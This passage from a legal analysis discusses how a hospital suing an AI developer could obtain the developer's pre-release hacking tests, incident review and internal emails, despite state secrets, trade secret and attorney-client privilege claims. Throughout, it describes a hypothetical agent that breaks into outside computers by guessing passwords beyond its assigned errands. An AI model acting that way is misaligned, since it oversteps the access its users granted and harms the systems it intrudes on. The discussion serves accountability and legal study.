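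The government might object that the rest of the page would reveal the score. If the engineer wrote "after a result like this we can't ship", readers would know that the score was high. This is the mosaic theory on a small scale, and a judge needs to see the page to assess the objection. The hospital could offer a substitute, such as an agreed statement that the developer received a government assessment of the agent's hacking ability before launch and then discussed limiting its use of passwords. That would give the jury the fact it needs without the score. The government could refuse, but it would have to explain why such a general statement is dangerous.

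A more basic problem for the hospital is that these emails may not exist. Staff are not allowed to discuss classified information on an ordinary email system. If the developer followed the rules, only employees with security clearances knew the score, and they discussed it on a secure system. If the engineer had a clearance but the manager who refused the change did not, the hospital could not use the score to prove what the manager knew. If staff did discuss the score in ordinary email, either the government had given them an unclassified version or someone had mishandled classified information. The existence of an unclassified version would undermine a later claim of secrecy. If someone had mishandled classified information, officials might collect the emails before the hospital's lawyers asked for them.

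The pre-release test is the safest of the three because the developer designed and ran it, and the result does not depend on any information from the government. But if the developer had already seen classified examples from the benchmark and built its own test around them, the government could claim secrecy for the parts that copied them. The hospital's lawyers should find out when the developer's staff first received classified information and concentrate on tests from before that day. For later tests, they should ask for the results separately from the task descriptions, because the number of break-ins may be safe to disclose even when the descriptions are not.

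Sending the test to the government would not turn it into a government secret either. If a developer could protect an embarrassing record by sending it to an agency, every developer would have a reason to do so. The developer would still have the original in its files, and that is what the hospital is requesting. The government could fairly object to revealing which records its reviewers had asked for, because that might show what they were worried about. The hospital could avoid this problem by requesting all of the developer's hacking tests without mentioning the review.

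### When anyone can test the model

The most obvious objection to secrecy is that people already know what these models can do. A developer may have published hacking results in its own safety reports. The government has also acted in public, and the Congressional Research Service writes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model "showing advanced cyber capabilities".

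After *Zubaydah*, public knowledge does not by itself defeat a privilege claim. But the harm in that case was to the CIA's relations with foreign intelligence services, and no foreign partner is relying on the developer to keep an agent's password guessing secret.

A model's abilities are also much easier for outsiders to check. Outsiders needed a witness or a document to find out where the CIA had held a prisoner, but anyone with an account can give a released agent 200 errands on a practice network and count how often it breaks into something. The hospital's expert could do this without the developer's records if the same version were still available. The expert could download an open model, though the framework does not cover open models. A court should therefore be very skeptical of a claim that a released model's general hacking ability is a state secret.

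The government would have a better case for secrecy where outsiders cannot run the experiment. Developers often test models with the safeguards off, and they keep some models for internal use only. Results from testing these models may describe abilities that the public has not seen. The full transcripts could also contain working methods for breaking into particular systems. A judge could reasonably remove these methods from the transcripts of the pre-release test. The hospital would lose little, since it needs to know how often the agent misbehaved and what the developer did about it.

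An experiment by the hospital's expert also can't show what the developer knew. If the expert tests the agent a year after the accident and it breaks into computers in 3% of trials, the developer can answer that nobody had noticed this before launch. Only the developer's own records can disprove that, and the government's secrecy claim is weakest for records the developer made on its own.

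## Trade secret claims and what courts have made AI developers hand over

A developer that wants to withhold its test results will probably call them trade secrets, meaning business information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Some evaluation records fit that definition. But a trade secret claim is much weaker than a state secrets claim, because a plaintiff who proves a need for the information can get it, and the judge can reduce the risk of a leak by restricting who reads it.

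### No absolute privilege

Federal courts handle trade secrets mainly through Rule 26(c)(1)(G) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The rule, as quoted in Justia's *Biazari v. Capital Safety, Inc. et al*, lets a judge order that a trade secret or other confidential commercial information "not be revealed or be revealed only in a specified way". The party seeking the order has to show good cause. *Confidential Discovery* (Reagan, 2012), a guide for federal judges, explains that this requires specific examples of a clearly defined and serious injury. Embarrassment is rarely enough, since a company has to show that the embarrassment would significantly harm its competitive and financial position.

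This is awkward for a developer whose real objection to handing over the pre-release test is that the results look bad. A rival might learn something from how the developer designed the test, but not much from the fact that the agent broke into other computers in 6 of 200 runs.

In *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court, quoting a treatise, wrote that "there is no absolute privilege for trade secrets and similar confidential information". Judges weigh the owner's interest in secrecy against the other side's need. The Court added in a footnote that trial courts rarely forbid all disclosure of trade secrets and more often restrict it to the lawyers or the parties. The case was a freedom of information dispute over whether the Federal Reserve could delay publishing its instructions for trading government securities, but courts have relied on the passage in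 discovery disputes ever since.

A plaintiff's need for evidence, or an offer to read it under a protective order, can help overcome a trade secret claim, but under *Reynolds* neither can overcome a valid claim of state secrets, however great the need. The difference makes sense if the danger of revealing a trade secret is that a competitor will copy it, because a plaintiff such as a hospital does not build AI models. Competitors could read published information, however, and xAI has used trade secret arguments against a California law that requires AI developers to publish information about their training data.

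Many states do have a trade secret privilege, and it applies even in federal court when the claims arise under state law, as the hospital's negligence and defective product claims do. California's version, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Evidence Code*, lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it if the refusal "will not tend to conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice". Texas has almost the same rule, and Texas Rules of Evidence's *Rule 507. Trade Secrets Privilege* adds that a judge who orders disclosure must take whatever protective measures the parties' interests and justice require. These privileges are qualified, and how much they protect depends on what "injustice" means, which courts worked out in a series of lawsuits about tires.

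### The recipe for rubber

Lydia Rios died in August 1988 when the tread came off one of her car's Firestone tires. Her family sued and asked for the tire's manufacturing specifications, including the recipes for its rubber compounds. The trial judge ordered Firestone to hand them over under a protective order. Firestone did not claim that the specifications were trade secrets, but it appealed to avoid handing over the recipes.

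The opinion by Newsom (1992), in *Bridgestone/Firestone, Inc. v. Superior Court (Rios)*, set out who has to prove what in California:

1. The owner proves that the information is a trade secret.
2. The plaintiff gives specific reasons to believe that the information is necessary to prove a material part of the case, or to answer a defense, and essential to a fair result.
3. The owner explains what is wrong with a protective order. If anyone proposes a substitute for the secret, the owner has to show that it would be just as fair and would not unduly burden the plaintiff.

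If the plaintiff makes the second showing, the judge must order disclosure unless the judge concludes, after weighing both sides' interests, that withholding the secret would not cause fraud or injustice.

The family lost at the second step. Its expert, Herbert Hindin, said the recipes would help him work out whether the tire was badly designed or badly made. But he never explained why he needed them in addition to the specifications, and he admitted that in another case he had drawn conclusions about a tire's design without any recipes. Newsom ruled that the recipes were helpful but that nobody had shown they were necessary.

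Newsom contrasted this with *Willson v. Superior Court* (1924), in which a flare exploded and injured a worker who was trying to use it. The court ordered the manufacturer to disclose the flare's ingredients. They were central to the case because the worker might have had to prove that the mixture was dangerously explosive.

Texas adopted much the same test six years later. After a tire blew out on a pickup truck, the truck crossed the median and killed Dora Pratt and her passenger. Pratt's heirs sued the tire's manufacturer and asked for the formula of the rubber that coats the tire's steel belts. They argued that when the two sides are not business competitors, a court should always order disclosure under a protective order. Phillips (1998) rejected this argument in *In Re Continental General Tire, Inc* because it would leave the trade secret privilege with no effect in such cases. The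 manufacturer argued that no protective order is safe, because an expert who learned the formula would be in demand for other lawsuits and might reveal it. Phillips rejected that argument too, because it amounted to asking for an absolute privilege.

Under the Texas test, the manufacturer first had to prove that the formula was a secret, which the heirs conceded. The heirs then had to prove that they needed it for a fair trial. Phillips described the federal courts' test as comparable, except that the owner must also show that disclosure would be harmful. The heirs had almost no evidence of need. At oral argument, their lawyers said their expert had found sulfur on the tire's belts and needed the formula to tell whether it belonged there. They had never given the trial judge any evidence for this, though it sounds like a good reason. Phillips left the heirs free to try again to prove need.

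In 2003, the plaintiffs in about 150 suits over Firestone tires and Ford Explorer rollovers also failed to get Firestone's formulas. The Texas Supreme Court said the trial judge had taken unusual care over secrecy, even ordering Firestone to supply the information on paper that nobody could photocopy. It still blocked disclosure because the plaintiffs had not shown a specific need. Law Journal Newsletters (2003) complained that the ruling gave no guidelines on what would be enough. A California appeals court treated software similarly in an unpublished 2011 ruling, applying Newsom's test and reversing an order to produce a company's source code, according to a law firm's post, *California court of appeal reverses trial court order compelling disclosure*.

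The owner of the secret won in all three tire cases, which may be surprising after the confident statement in *Merrill*. Plaintiffs probably lose less often than these cases suggest, because the cases reached higher courts only after a trial judge had ordered disclosure and the manufacturer chose to fight the order. When a company complies, there is usually no published opinion. But the cases do show that a plaintiff must still prove need when a protective order is in place.

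### A formula or a test result

In the hospital's case, the closest equivalents to a rubber recipe are the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its behavior, and the developer's training method. The hospital did not ask for these and would be wise not to. They are very valuable to competitors, and an expert would struggle to explain why proving that a product was unsafe requires reading billions of numbers.

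The pre-release test is more like a test of a finished tire. The manufacturers' own experts in both cases said that a tire's performance depends on the physical properties of the finished product, not on its formula. The hospital can quote this to explain why it wants test results, but the developer can also quote it to argue that the hospital's expert should buy access to the finished agent and test it. That argument is reasonable if the question is whether the agent is dangerous, but new tests would not show what the developer knew before launch.

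An AI expert would repeat Hindin's mistake by swearing only that the full test record "would assist" the analysis. It would be better to explain why each part of the record is necessary. Without the settings, nobody can tell whether the safeguards were on. The transcripts are needed because nobody can tell from a count of six break-ins whether the agent guessed passwords, as it did at the hospital, or did something unrelated. The date and the list of recipients are needed to prove who knew. A judge could then order the developer to hand over the parts the hospital has justified, even if the developer persuades the judge to protect the rest.

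The hospital can also use the developer's own defenses to show that it needs the withheld information. Firestone told the trial judge it would cross-examine Hindin about his knowledge of the formulas it was withholding. It dropped the plan on appeal, and Newsom noted that the family could ask the judge to forbid any mention of the formulas at trial. If the judge refused, the family could ask for the formulas again. Similarly, a developer that argues its pre-release test was artificial or used an outdated version should have to either hand over the details that would prove this or drop the argument.

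The official comments on California's trade secret privilege also support disclosure, which they say may be essential to reveal "the improper use of dangerous materials by the party asserting the privilege". A developer that kept selling an agent after seeing it break into computers fits that description reasonably well, although the drafters were not thinking of software.

### Who gets to read it

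Once a judge decides that the hospital needs a trade secret, the parties argue over how to protect it. The most common strict safeguard is a lawyers-only order, which lets the hospital's lawyers read a document but not show it to the hospital. Reagan explains that courts look at whether a person makes competitive decisions, so they sometimes deny access to a company's in-house lawyers but allow it for outside ones. Nobody at the hospital competes with an AI developer, but the hospital's expert raises a harder question, because many people who understand AI testing have worked for a rival lab or hope to. Under Phillips, a judge should take seriously any specific evidence that an expert's ties to a rival put the secret at risk, and the developer could fairly ask for a different expert.

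Courts often order supervised inspection of source code and other material that is easy to copy. The expert goes to an office chosen by the developer or its lawyers and reads the material on a computer with no internet connection. The expert may take notes and request printouts of short passages, but cannot copy files. Supervised inspection would suit the pre-release transcripts if they contain working attack methods.

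Inspection also has problems because the plaintiff's experts work on the defendant's equipment. In November 2024, lawyers for The New York Times told a court that OpenAI engineers had erased some of their work from a machine OpenAI had provided for searching its training data. The lawyers said they had no reason to think this was deliberate, and OpenAI disputed their account, but the experts had to redo some of the work. An inspection order should therefore require the developer to preserve the experts' files and keep its own staff from reading them.

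The developer could also run the hospital's experiment itself. If it has kept the version of the agent that caused the damage, the hospital's expert could write 200 errands, the developer could run them under supervision, and both sides could receive the transcripts. That would answer some questions about the design without the developer handing over the model. It would not replace the original test, for the same reason that testing the released agent does not.

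In large cases, the parties often ask for a blanket protective order, which lets each side stamp its own documents as confidential without asking the judge each time. The stamp is provisional, Reagan writes, and if the other side challenges it, the company has to justify secrecy for that document. The American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, complains that corporate defendants stamp nearly everything and that plaintiffs have little practical ability to object. The group has an interest in saying so, but companies have an obvious incentive to overuse the stamp, because stamping a document takes almost no effort, while challenging 50,000 stamps could take a hospital's lawyers months.

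Developers can reply that protective orders sometimes fail. Reagan describes a case against the drug company Eli Lilly in which an expert witness wanted to spread confidential documents. He encouraged a lawyer to subpoena them from him in a barely related case, and they soon reached the press. An appeals court upheld orders to return the documents and stop spreading them, but reporters had already read them. A leaked method for disabling a model's safeguards could be more dangerous than a leaked sales memo. That is a good reason to have the hospital's lawyers inspect such material under supervision, but not to withhold it from them entirely.

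### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The largest known order requiring an AI developer to hand over records involved a dispute over privacy, not trade secrets. In the New York copyright cases, The New York Times and other news organizations asked for 120 million conversations from OpenAI's logs to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, then proposed to search that sample and hand over only the conversations that seemed to involve the plaintiffs' work.

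On November 7, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing information that could identify users. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant to the case and that handing them over would invade the privacy of people not involved in it. In December, Wang refused to reconsider. District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed the order on January 5, 2026, agreeing that even conversations without any copied articles were relevant to OpenAI's fair use defense. He found that Wang had given enough weight to privacy by limiting the sample, relying on the removal of identifying details and keeping the logs under a protective order, and that she was not required to choose the least intrusive form of discovery.

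Privacy and trade secret objections call for different remedies. A developer can largely protect users' privacy by removing names and other personal details, but removing users' names does nothing to protect the developer's own trade secrets. The order is therefore only indirect evidence of how a judge would treat a trade secret claim over safety tests.

The privacy objection should be less of an obstacle for the hospital. If the developer made up the tasks in the pre-release test, the test contains no one's private information. Logs of real incidents raise a harder privacy problem, because an agent working for one customer may have read another customer's files, but a court could handle those logs as Wang did.

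The order is more useful on scale. Developers can say they have too many transcripts to hand over, and a random sample is a natural compromise. Whether a sample helps a plaintiff depends on how rare the behavior is. If an agent breaks into an outside system once in every million sessions, a sample of 20 million should contain about 20 cases. A sample of 20,000 would have about a 98% chance of containing none, and the developer could then present the empty sample as evidence of safety. For rare behavior, the hospital should ask for a targeted search as well as a sample. It should also ask for the search method, so that its expert can judge what the search would have missed.

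OpenAI has also fought in these cases over messages involving its lawyers, which is a dispute about lawyer-client confidentiality.

### The Tumbler Ridge chats

The most recent ruling was about the public's access rather than the plaintiffs'. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she opened another. Survivors, victims' families and the province's government are suing OpenAI for negligence in California, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, is also a defendant. Altman had written to the town that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI did not alert the police to the banned account.

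The plaintiffs already had the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, but OpenAI and Altman wanted the court to keep them sealed. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on December 3, 2026. According to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she found that OpenAI and Altman had not given specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's interest in access. She called a "blanket" request "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already reported many of the conversations. She ordered the release of the documents on December 8.

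OpenAI gave three reasons for secrecy, and none was a trade secret claim. It cited British Columbia's privacy law, but Corley found the reference vague and noted that nobody from the province had asserted a privacy interest in more than a month. It cited the police investigation, but the police had not asked for sealing and the province opposed it. It also cited the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts when companies may disclose users' electronic communications, but OpenAI did not show that the act covers ChatGPT.

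The last point could also affect discovery, because the act generally stops the companies it covers from giving private litigants the contents of users' messages without consent. If another court decided that the act covers chatbots, a developer might have a legal ground for withholding conversations, but not for withholding its own tests.

At the plaintiffs' request, Corley did allow redactions for conversations in which ChatGPT gave "tactical advice and operational guidance" on making explosives or other weapons. The two sides have 14 days to discuss a narrow proposal for filing those passages under seal, so the court can still consider them. She rejected the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because a central issue in the cases is how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems.

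A court should treat the hospital's transcripts in roughly the same way. The public does not need a working method of attack, but it has a good claim to know that the agent attacked and how the developer responded. Corley's order decided what the public may read in documents already before the court, so it does not help the hospital get the transcripts. A developer could lose the argument over public access and still withhold its internal tests in discovery.

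### Safety tests in the injury suits

Few public rulings deal with the records that matter most to the hospital. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California state court in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, alleged that OpenAI had rushed the safety testing of the model he was using. News outlets do not seem to have reported any ruling on whether OpenAI must hand over those tests. That is only weak evidence that no such ruling exists, because state trial judges often decide discovery disputes in short, unpublished orders. The parties may also resolve the dispute themselves, without a ruling.

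*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the death of a 14-year-old who had used the company's chatbots, got further than most such cases. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. It is unclear whether the judge ruled on any safety records before then, but a settlement normally ends disputes over discovery.

A developer can also try to end a suit before discovery gets far. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI argues it had no way of knowing the shooter's plans and no duty to warn anyone. If the judge dismisses the suit because OpenAI had no duty, the plaintiff may never see what the company knew. If the suit continues and OpenAI still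 says it could not have foreseen the danger, its records become much harder to withhold, because they are the best evidence of whether it could have.

Apple, a competitor, has had more success. It sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that former Apple employees had taken trade secrets to their new employer. On October 13, Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI and the other defendants to respond quickly to a limited set of requests for records. He also allowed Apple to question three individuals and representatives of OpenAI and its hardware company, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). He refused some of what Apple wanted. Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* reports that he called Apple's worries about the preservation of some evidence "well-taken". The records have nothing to do with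 safety, but the same worry applies to agent transcripts. They take up a lot of storage and a company may delete them routinely, so the hospital should demand their preservation on the day it learns of the damage.

These cases are less reassuring than the rules. Courts have ordered an AI company to hand over millions of users' conversations and some corporate records, but it is hard to find a public decision that forced an AI company to produce its safety tests despite a trade secret objection. The tire cases are still the best guide to how a court would rule on such an objection.

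### Getting the evaluator's copy

The hospital can also subpoena the evaluator for its copy of the outside report. The evaluator can't refuse solely because it promised the developer confidentiality, but it may have a better objection as an expert whom nobody in the lawsuit has hired.

The closest ruling involves voting machines. Dominion Voting Systems was suing Herring Networks, owner of the news channel OAN, for defamation over its claims about the 2020 election. Herring subpoenaed J. Alex Halderman, a University of Michigan computer scientist who had found security flaws in Dominion's machines, to testify. Halderman argued that duties of confidentiality in other cases justified blocking the subpoena entirely. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan rejected that argument in its January 2025 *Opinion and Order Granting Motion to Quash or Modify Non-Party Subpoena*.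 Quoting an earlier decision, Judge David Lawson wrote that a confidentiality agreement does not make material "protected matter". Another court's protective order deserves respect, but Lawson thought the questioning was unlikely to reach the few technical details in Halderman's report that were still secret.

Lawson blocked the subpoena anyway. Rule 45 of the federal rules, in the text published by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, has two provisions that can protect an evaluator. The first lets a judge block a demand for trade secrets or other confidential research. The second lets a judge block a demand for an expert's opinion, or for information that doesn't describe the specific events in dispute and comes from a study "that was not requested by a party". This second provision is meant to stop litigants from taking an expert's work without paying for it.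 Halderman had learned what he knew by studying the machines for other clients or for his own research, so Herring could not make him share it for free.

An AI evaluator could make the same argument, since a report written before launch does not describe the break-in at the hospital and contains a good deal of opinion. But if the developer asked for the evaluation and is now the defendant, then a party did request the study, and the rule, read literally, would not protect it. No court seems to have decided this for an AI evaluator, and the argument against protection would be weaker if the evaluator had tested a public model on its own initiative.

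A litigant can sometimes get even a protected study. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania explained in another subpoena dispute that a litigant can obtain confidential research or expert material by showing a substantial need, if the court can set conditions that accommodate the outsider. Herring did not try to show that it needed Halderman in particular, and Lawson saw no reason why it could not hire its own expert. The hospital may be able to show a greater need if the evaluator tested a version that the developer never released or has since withdrawn, because no new expert could repeat the work.

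The hospital should keep its demand narrow. Lawson distinguished an expert's factual record from the expert's opinions and analysis, and noted that courts protect facts less. Requesting the finished report and raw test logs is therefore safer than questioning the evaluator about its current opinion of the developer. Producing existing documents would also burden a small nonprofit less. A US subpoena may not reach a foreign evaluator with no presence in the United States.

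Asking the developer for its copy is simpler, because the developer is a party to the suit and cannot claim to be an unpaid expert. The evaluator's files are most useful for what the developer might not have, such as early drafts and notes on passages the developer asked the evaluator to cut. They also help check whether the developer has handed over everything.

### What the public never sees

Even if the hospital gets every record it wants, the public may learn little. Reagan writes that neither the public nor the press has a right to documents that the two sides exchange but do not file. If the case settles before a party attaches the pre-release test to an important motion, the test may never enter the court's files. Settlement terms are often confidential, and protective orders commonly require the plaintiff's lawyers to return or destroy what they received.

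Outsiders may be too late to challenge a protective order once the case closes. In *Bond v. Utreras*, a suit against police officers, a trial judge lifted such an order so that a journalist could read citizens' complaints. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, reversed the decision because the suit had ended in a settlement and the journalist had no standing to challenge the order. A reporter who wants to see a developer's safety tests would do better to ask before the lawsuit ends.

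This gives a developer a reason to pay well for an early settlement. The hospital, which has scanners to replace, has little reason to refuse. The next victim's lawyers then have to start again without knowing what the first ones found. In *Biazari*, a woman suing over a safety device wanted to share confidential documents with the lawyers in parallel suits, to save money and plan together. Courts can allow this, and Reagan cites appeals courts that favored it because it avoids repeating the same discovery. A sharing clause is easier to get into the protective order at the start than to add later, when the developer can say it relied on the original terms.

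Texas restricts the sealing of court records more than most places do. Its Rule 76a can treat even unfiled discovery as a court record if it concerns something with a "probable adverse effect upon the general public health or safety". Anyone may ask the court to open such material at any time. In *Continental General Tire*, the manufacturer argued that this made every protective order unreliable. Phillips replied that a document could still stay sealed if it met the rule's standard, and that trade secret status counted in favor of sealing.

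## Legal advice and safety reports as grounds for withholding

When a developer claims that a document is a trade secret, the plaintiff's lawyers can usually still read it under restrictions. A claim of legal confidentiality can keep the document from them entirely, and a developer can make that claim without the government's help. Of the five records the hospital seeks, the incident review is the most likely to be withheld this way, because the developer's lawyers ordered it.

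### What lawyers' confidentiality covers

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of getting or giving legal advice, even when the other side needs them. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied the privilege to communications between a company's lawyers and its ordinary employees, but said it does not protect the underlying facts. The hospital's lawyers can't ask an engineer what she told the developer's lawyers, but they can ask her what the agent did. Emailing the pre-release test to the legal department doesn't make it privileged either.

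A separate rule, work product protection, covers documents that a company or its representatives prepare because they expect a lawsuit. An opponent can still get the factual parts by showing that it has a substantial need for them and can't obtain the equivalent without undue hardship, but courts protect the lawyers' opinions and strategy almost completely. Suppose the developer's reviewers reran the agent on the same errand the morning after the break-in, before anyone changed the model. If that version no longer exists, the hospital can't repeat the experiment, so it has a good argument for seeing the results.

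Both protections depend on why a document exists, and safety work often has several purposes. For attorney-client privilege, federal courts commonly ask whether legal advice was the primary purpose of a communication. In a 2014 case involving the contractor Kellogg Brown & Root, the D.C. Circuit asked only whether legal advice was one of the significant purposes. The Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about which test applies, but dismissed it in January 2023 without deciding. For work product, many courts ask whether the company would have produced much the same document if it had not expected a lawsuit.

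A claim to withhold the pre-release test should fail on either ground, since a developer runs such tests to decide whether a model is ready to ship. In the emails, the manager's reply that the change would delay the launch is a business message even if a lawyer received a copy. If the manager also asked the lawyer whether launching would expose the company to lawsuits, a judge would black out that paragraph and leave the rest.

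A developer could try to keep its safety test results out of court by having its lawyers commission all the tests. It would then have to persuade a judge that it would not have run similar tests anyway, which would be hard if it had published a policy of testing every new model before release.

### The report on the Capital One breach

The best-known ruling on an investigation like the hospital's followed a 2019 data breach at the bank Capital One, in which a hacker took personal data on about 106 million people. The bank had kept a cybersecurity firm, Mandiant, on call since 2015. After the breach, the bank's outside lawyers, Debevoise & Plimpton, signed a new agreement under which Mandiant would do the same kind of work on the same terms, but take directions from the lawyers and report to them. When customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report, Capital One claimed work product protection.

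In May 2020, Magistrate Judge John Anderson ordered the bank to hand over the report. He accepted that the bank expected lawsuits when Mandiant began its work, but found it had not shown that the report would have been substantially different if no lawsuits had been expected. The bank had first paid Mandiant from a retainer that it recorded as a business expense, not a legal one. It had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. In June, Judge Anthony Trenga, who also interviewed his colleagues about state secrets, upheld the order.

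The retailer Target was more successful at withholding evidence after its 2013 data breach because it ran two separate investigations. One team worked out what had happened for ordinary business reasons, and the other helped the lawyers prepare for litigation. In 2015, a federal court in Minnesota let Target withhold most of the second team's work, partly because the plaintiffs could learn how the breach happened from other material.

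So lawyers having ordered the hospital review does little to show that the developer can withhold it. If the developer has a standing procedure for investigating its agents' misbehavior, or an AI law requires it to report such incidents, it would probably have investigated anyway. The hospital should ask who paid for the review, who read it, and whether engineers used it to change the agent. A developer that kept one copy in the legal department has a much better claim to secrecy than one that sent the review to its whole safety team.

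The developer would probably cite a 2025 ruling about FirstEnergy, a utility that had hired law firms to investigate a bribery scandal. The trial judge thought the company had wanted the results for business decisions, such as whom to fire. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio and nearby states, still protected the investigations because the company had sought legal advice, and how it later used that advice did not matter. The ruling helps a developer whose lawyers actually ran the review, but gives weaker support for withholding a technical report that engineers wrote mainly to repair a product. A judge might well split the hospital's review, releasing the technical findings and protecting the lawyers' interview notes and their view of the company's liability.

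A newer problem for developers is that their chats with AI models about legal matters may not be protected. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled on the case of Bradley Heppner, a criminal defendant who had discussed his case with the consumer version of Claude and then given the results to his lawyers. Debevoise's *Judge Rakoff Issues Written Opinion that AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected* (2026) explains that Rakoff rejected both attorney-client privilege and work-product protection, even though Heppner had included information from his lawyers and intended to share the results with them. Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff also found that the chats were not confidential and that no lawyer had directed them, according to O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026).

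Engineers at an AI company are likely to ask a model why an agent went wrong. If one did so before any lawyer was involved, the hospital could cite the Heppner ruling to request the conversation. The developer could at least answer that conversations with its internal model are confidential, unlike those with a consumer chatbot.

### OpenAI's deleted books

The largest dispute so far over an AI company's legal messages is part of a copyright case against OpenAI. In 2018, an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from Library Genesis, an online collection. OpenAI made them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, which it used to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted the datasets in mid-2022, and authors suing the company want to know why. If OpenAI infringed their copyrights willfully, a court could award up to $150,000 per work.

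OpenAI's outside lawyers wrote in March 2024 that the company had deleted the datasets "due to their non-use". In January 2025, the authors questioned Michael Trinh, an OpenAI lawyer, who testified that lawyers had been involved in the decision. He refused to say more, on instructions from OpenAI's counsel. The company later tried to withdraw its statements about non-use, and then told the court that all its reasons for the deletion were privileged.

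On November 24, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over its lawyers' 2022 messages about the deletion and Library Genesis. She found that OpenAI had disclosed a supposedly privileged reason for the deletion by mentioning non-use, had kept changing its position, and had put its good faith at issue by denying that it infringed willfully. Bloomberg Law's *In Rare Move, OpenAI Must Share Lawyer Records* (2025) called the order "extraordinarily rare".

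OpenAI objected, and at a hearing in January 2026 Judge Sidney Stein said its changing stance was "not a good look", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). He nevertheless ruled for the company on February 6. Stein explained in *Opinion & Order* (2026) that the statement about non-use revealed no legal advice, so OpenAI could not have waived privilege by making it. He called some of its later wording "inartful" but thought it had consistently claimed privilege over its communications with lawyers.

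Stein's third point, which matters most for other lawsuits, was that a company puts its lawyers' advice at issue by relying on it, for example by having employees testify that they believed their conduct was lawful, but not by denying the plaintiff's accusation. OpenAI had promised not to offer evidence of what it believed about the law, and Stein said it could still dispute willfulness with other facts. Whitford (2026), in *OpenAI privilege order precludes difficult defense calculus for AI companies*, called this a "reassuring message" to the industry.

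The hospital's developer could therefore deny that it was careless without disclosing its lawyers' files. But if an executive told the jury that the legal department had cleared the launch, the hospital could ask for the department's advice. The same should apply to the incident review, so a developer that quotes the review's favorable findings at trial will struggle to withhold the rest.

Stein also helped plaintiffs when he described OpenAI's instruction to Trinh not to answer a question about non-privileged facts as "improper". The hospital can ask why the developer left the password guessing in place, and the developer has to give any reason that did not come from legal advice. The developer could say, as OpenAI did, that it has no such reason, but the manager's email about the delay would make that hard to believe.

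The remaining exception is that courts do not protect communications with a lawyer that further a crime or fraud. Wang privately read a sample of OpenAI's messages and found that the exception did not apply, and Stein agreed. The plaintiffs needed probable cause to believe that the messages themselves furthered or helped conceal a crime. Consulting lawyers about a risky launch would not meet that standard, but using their advice to destroy the agent's transcripts after the hospital complained might.

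### Courts and candid self-criticism

Some companies have asked judges for a broader protection that applies even when no lawyer was involved. They argue that employees will not write honestly about their mistakes if an opponent in a lawsuit can read what they wrote. This protection, often called the self-critical analysis privilege, goes back to *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970). In that case, a federal judge in Washington refused to give a dead patient's family the minutes of meetings in which hospital staff had reviewed the patient's care. He thought doctors would stop criticizing one another if malpractice lawyers could quote them.

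Most federal courts have since rejected this privilege or kept it very narrow. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured ship worker asked for the minutes of safety meetings held before his accident. The Ninth Circuit ordered disclosure, reasoning that companies review safety even without the privilege, to avoid accidents and the lawsuits that follow. The court left open whether the privilege might cover reviews done after an accident, but later said it had never recognized the privilege.

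The Supreme Court had already been skeptical of the claim that disclosure discourages honesty. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), a discrimination case, it refused to let the university withhold professors' confidential reviews of colleagues seeking tenure. The Court thought some reviewers might become less frank, but that others would support their criticism with specific examples. It also preferred to leave new privileges of this kind to Congress.

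The pre-release test closely resembles the safety meetings in *Dowling*. The incident review has a stronger claim to the privilege because it followed the accident, but a developer would be unwise to rely on this argument. State law governs privilege when a federal court hears state claims like the hospital's. In California, where several of the largest developers have their headquarters, judges may not create privileges, and a state appeals court rejected this one for that reason in *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996).

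### Protections that legislatures wrote

Legislatures have been more willing to protect safety reports, but they usually protect a particular report or analysis and leave the facts available.

| Federal law | What it keeps from the plaintiff or the jury | What the plaintiff can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 | Analyses that a hospital prepares for an outside patient safety organization and reports to it | Medical records and other records the hospital keeps separately |
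| Law on civil air accident investigations | The safety board's report on the probable cause | Investigators' factual reports, the wreckage and witnesses |
| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 | Incident reports to the government under that Act, and records made solely to prepare them | Logs and anything made for another purpose |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Probably nothing, as long as the plaintiff asks the company and not the government | The company's own records |

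The limits have caused a lot of litigation. In 2017, the Florida Supreme Court held that hospitals could not use the patient safety law to withhold incident reports that state law already required them to make. If Congress wrote a similar protection for AI, a developer legally required to report AI incidents could face the same argument.

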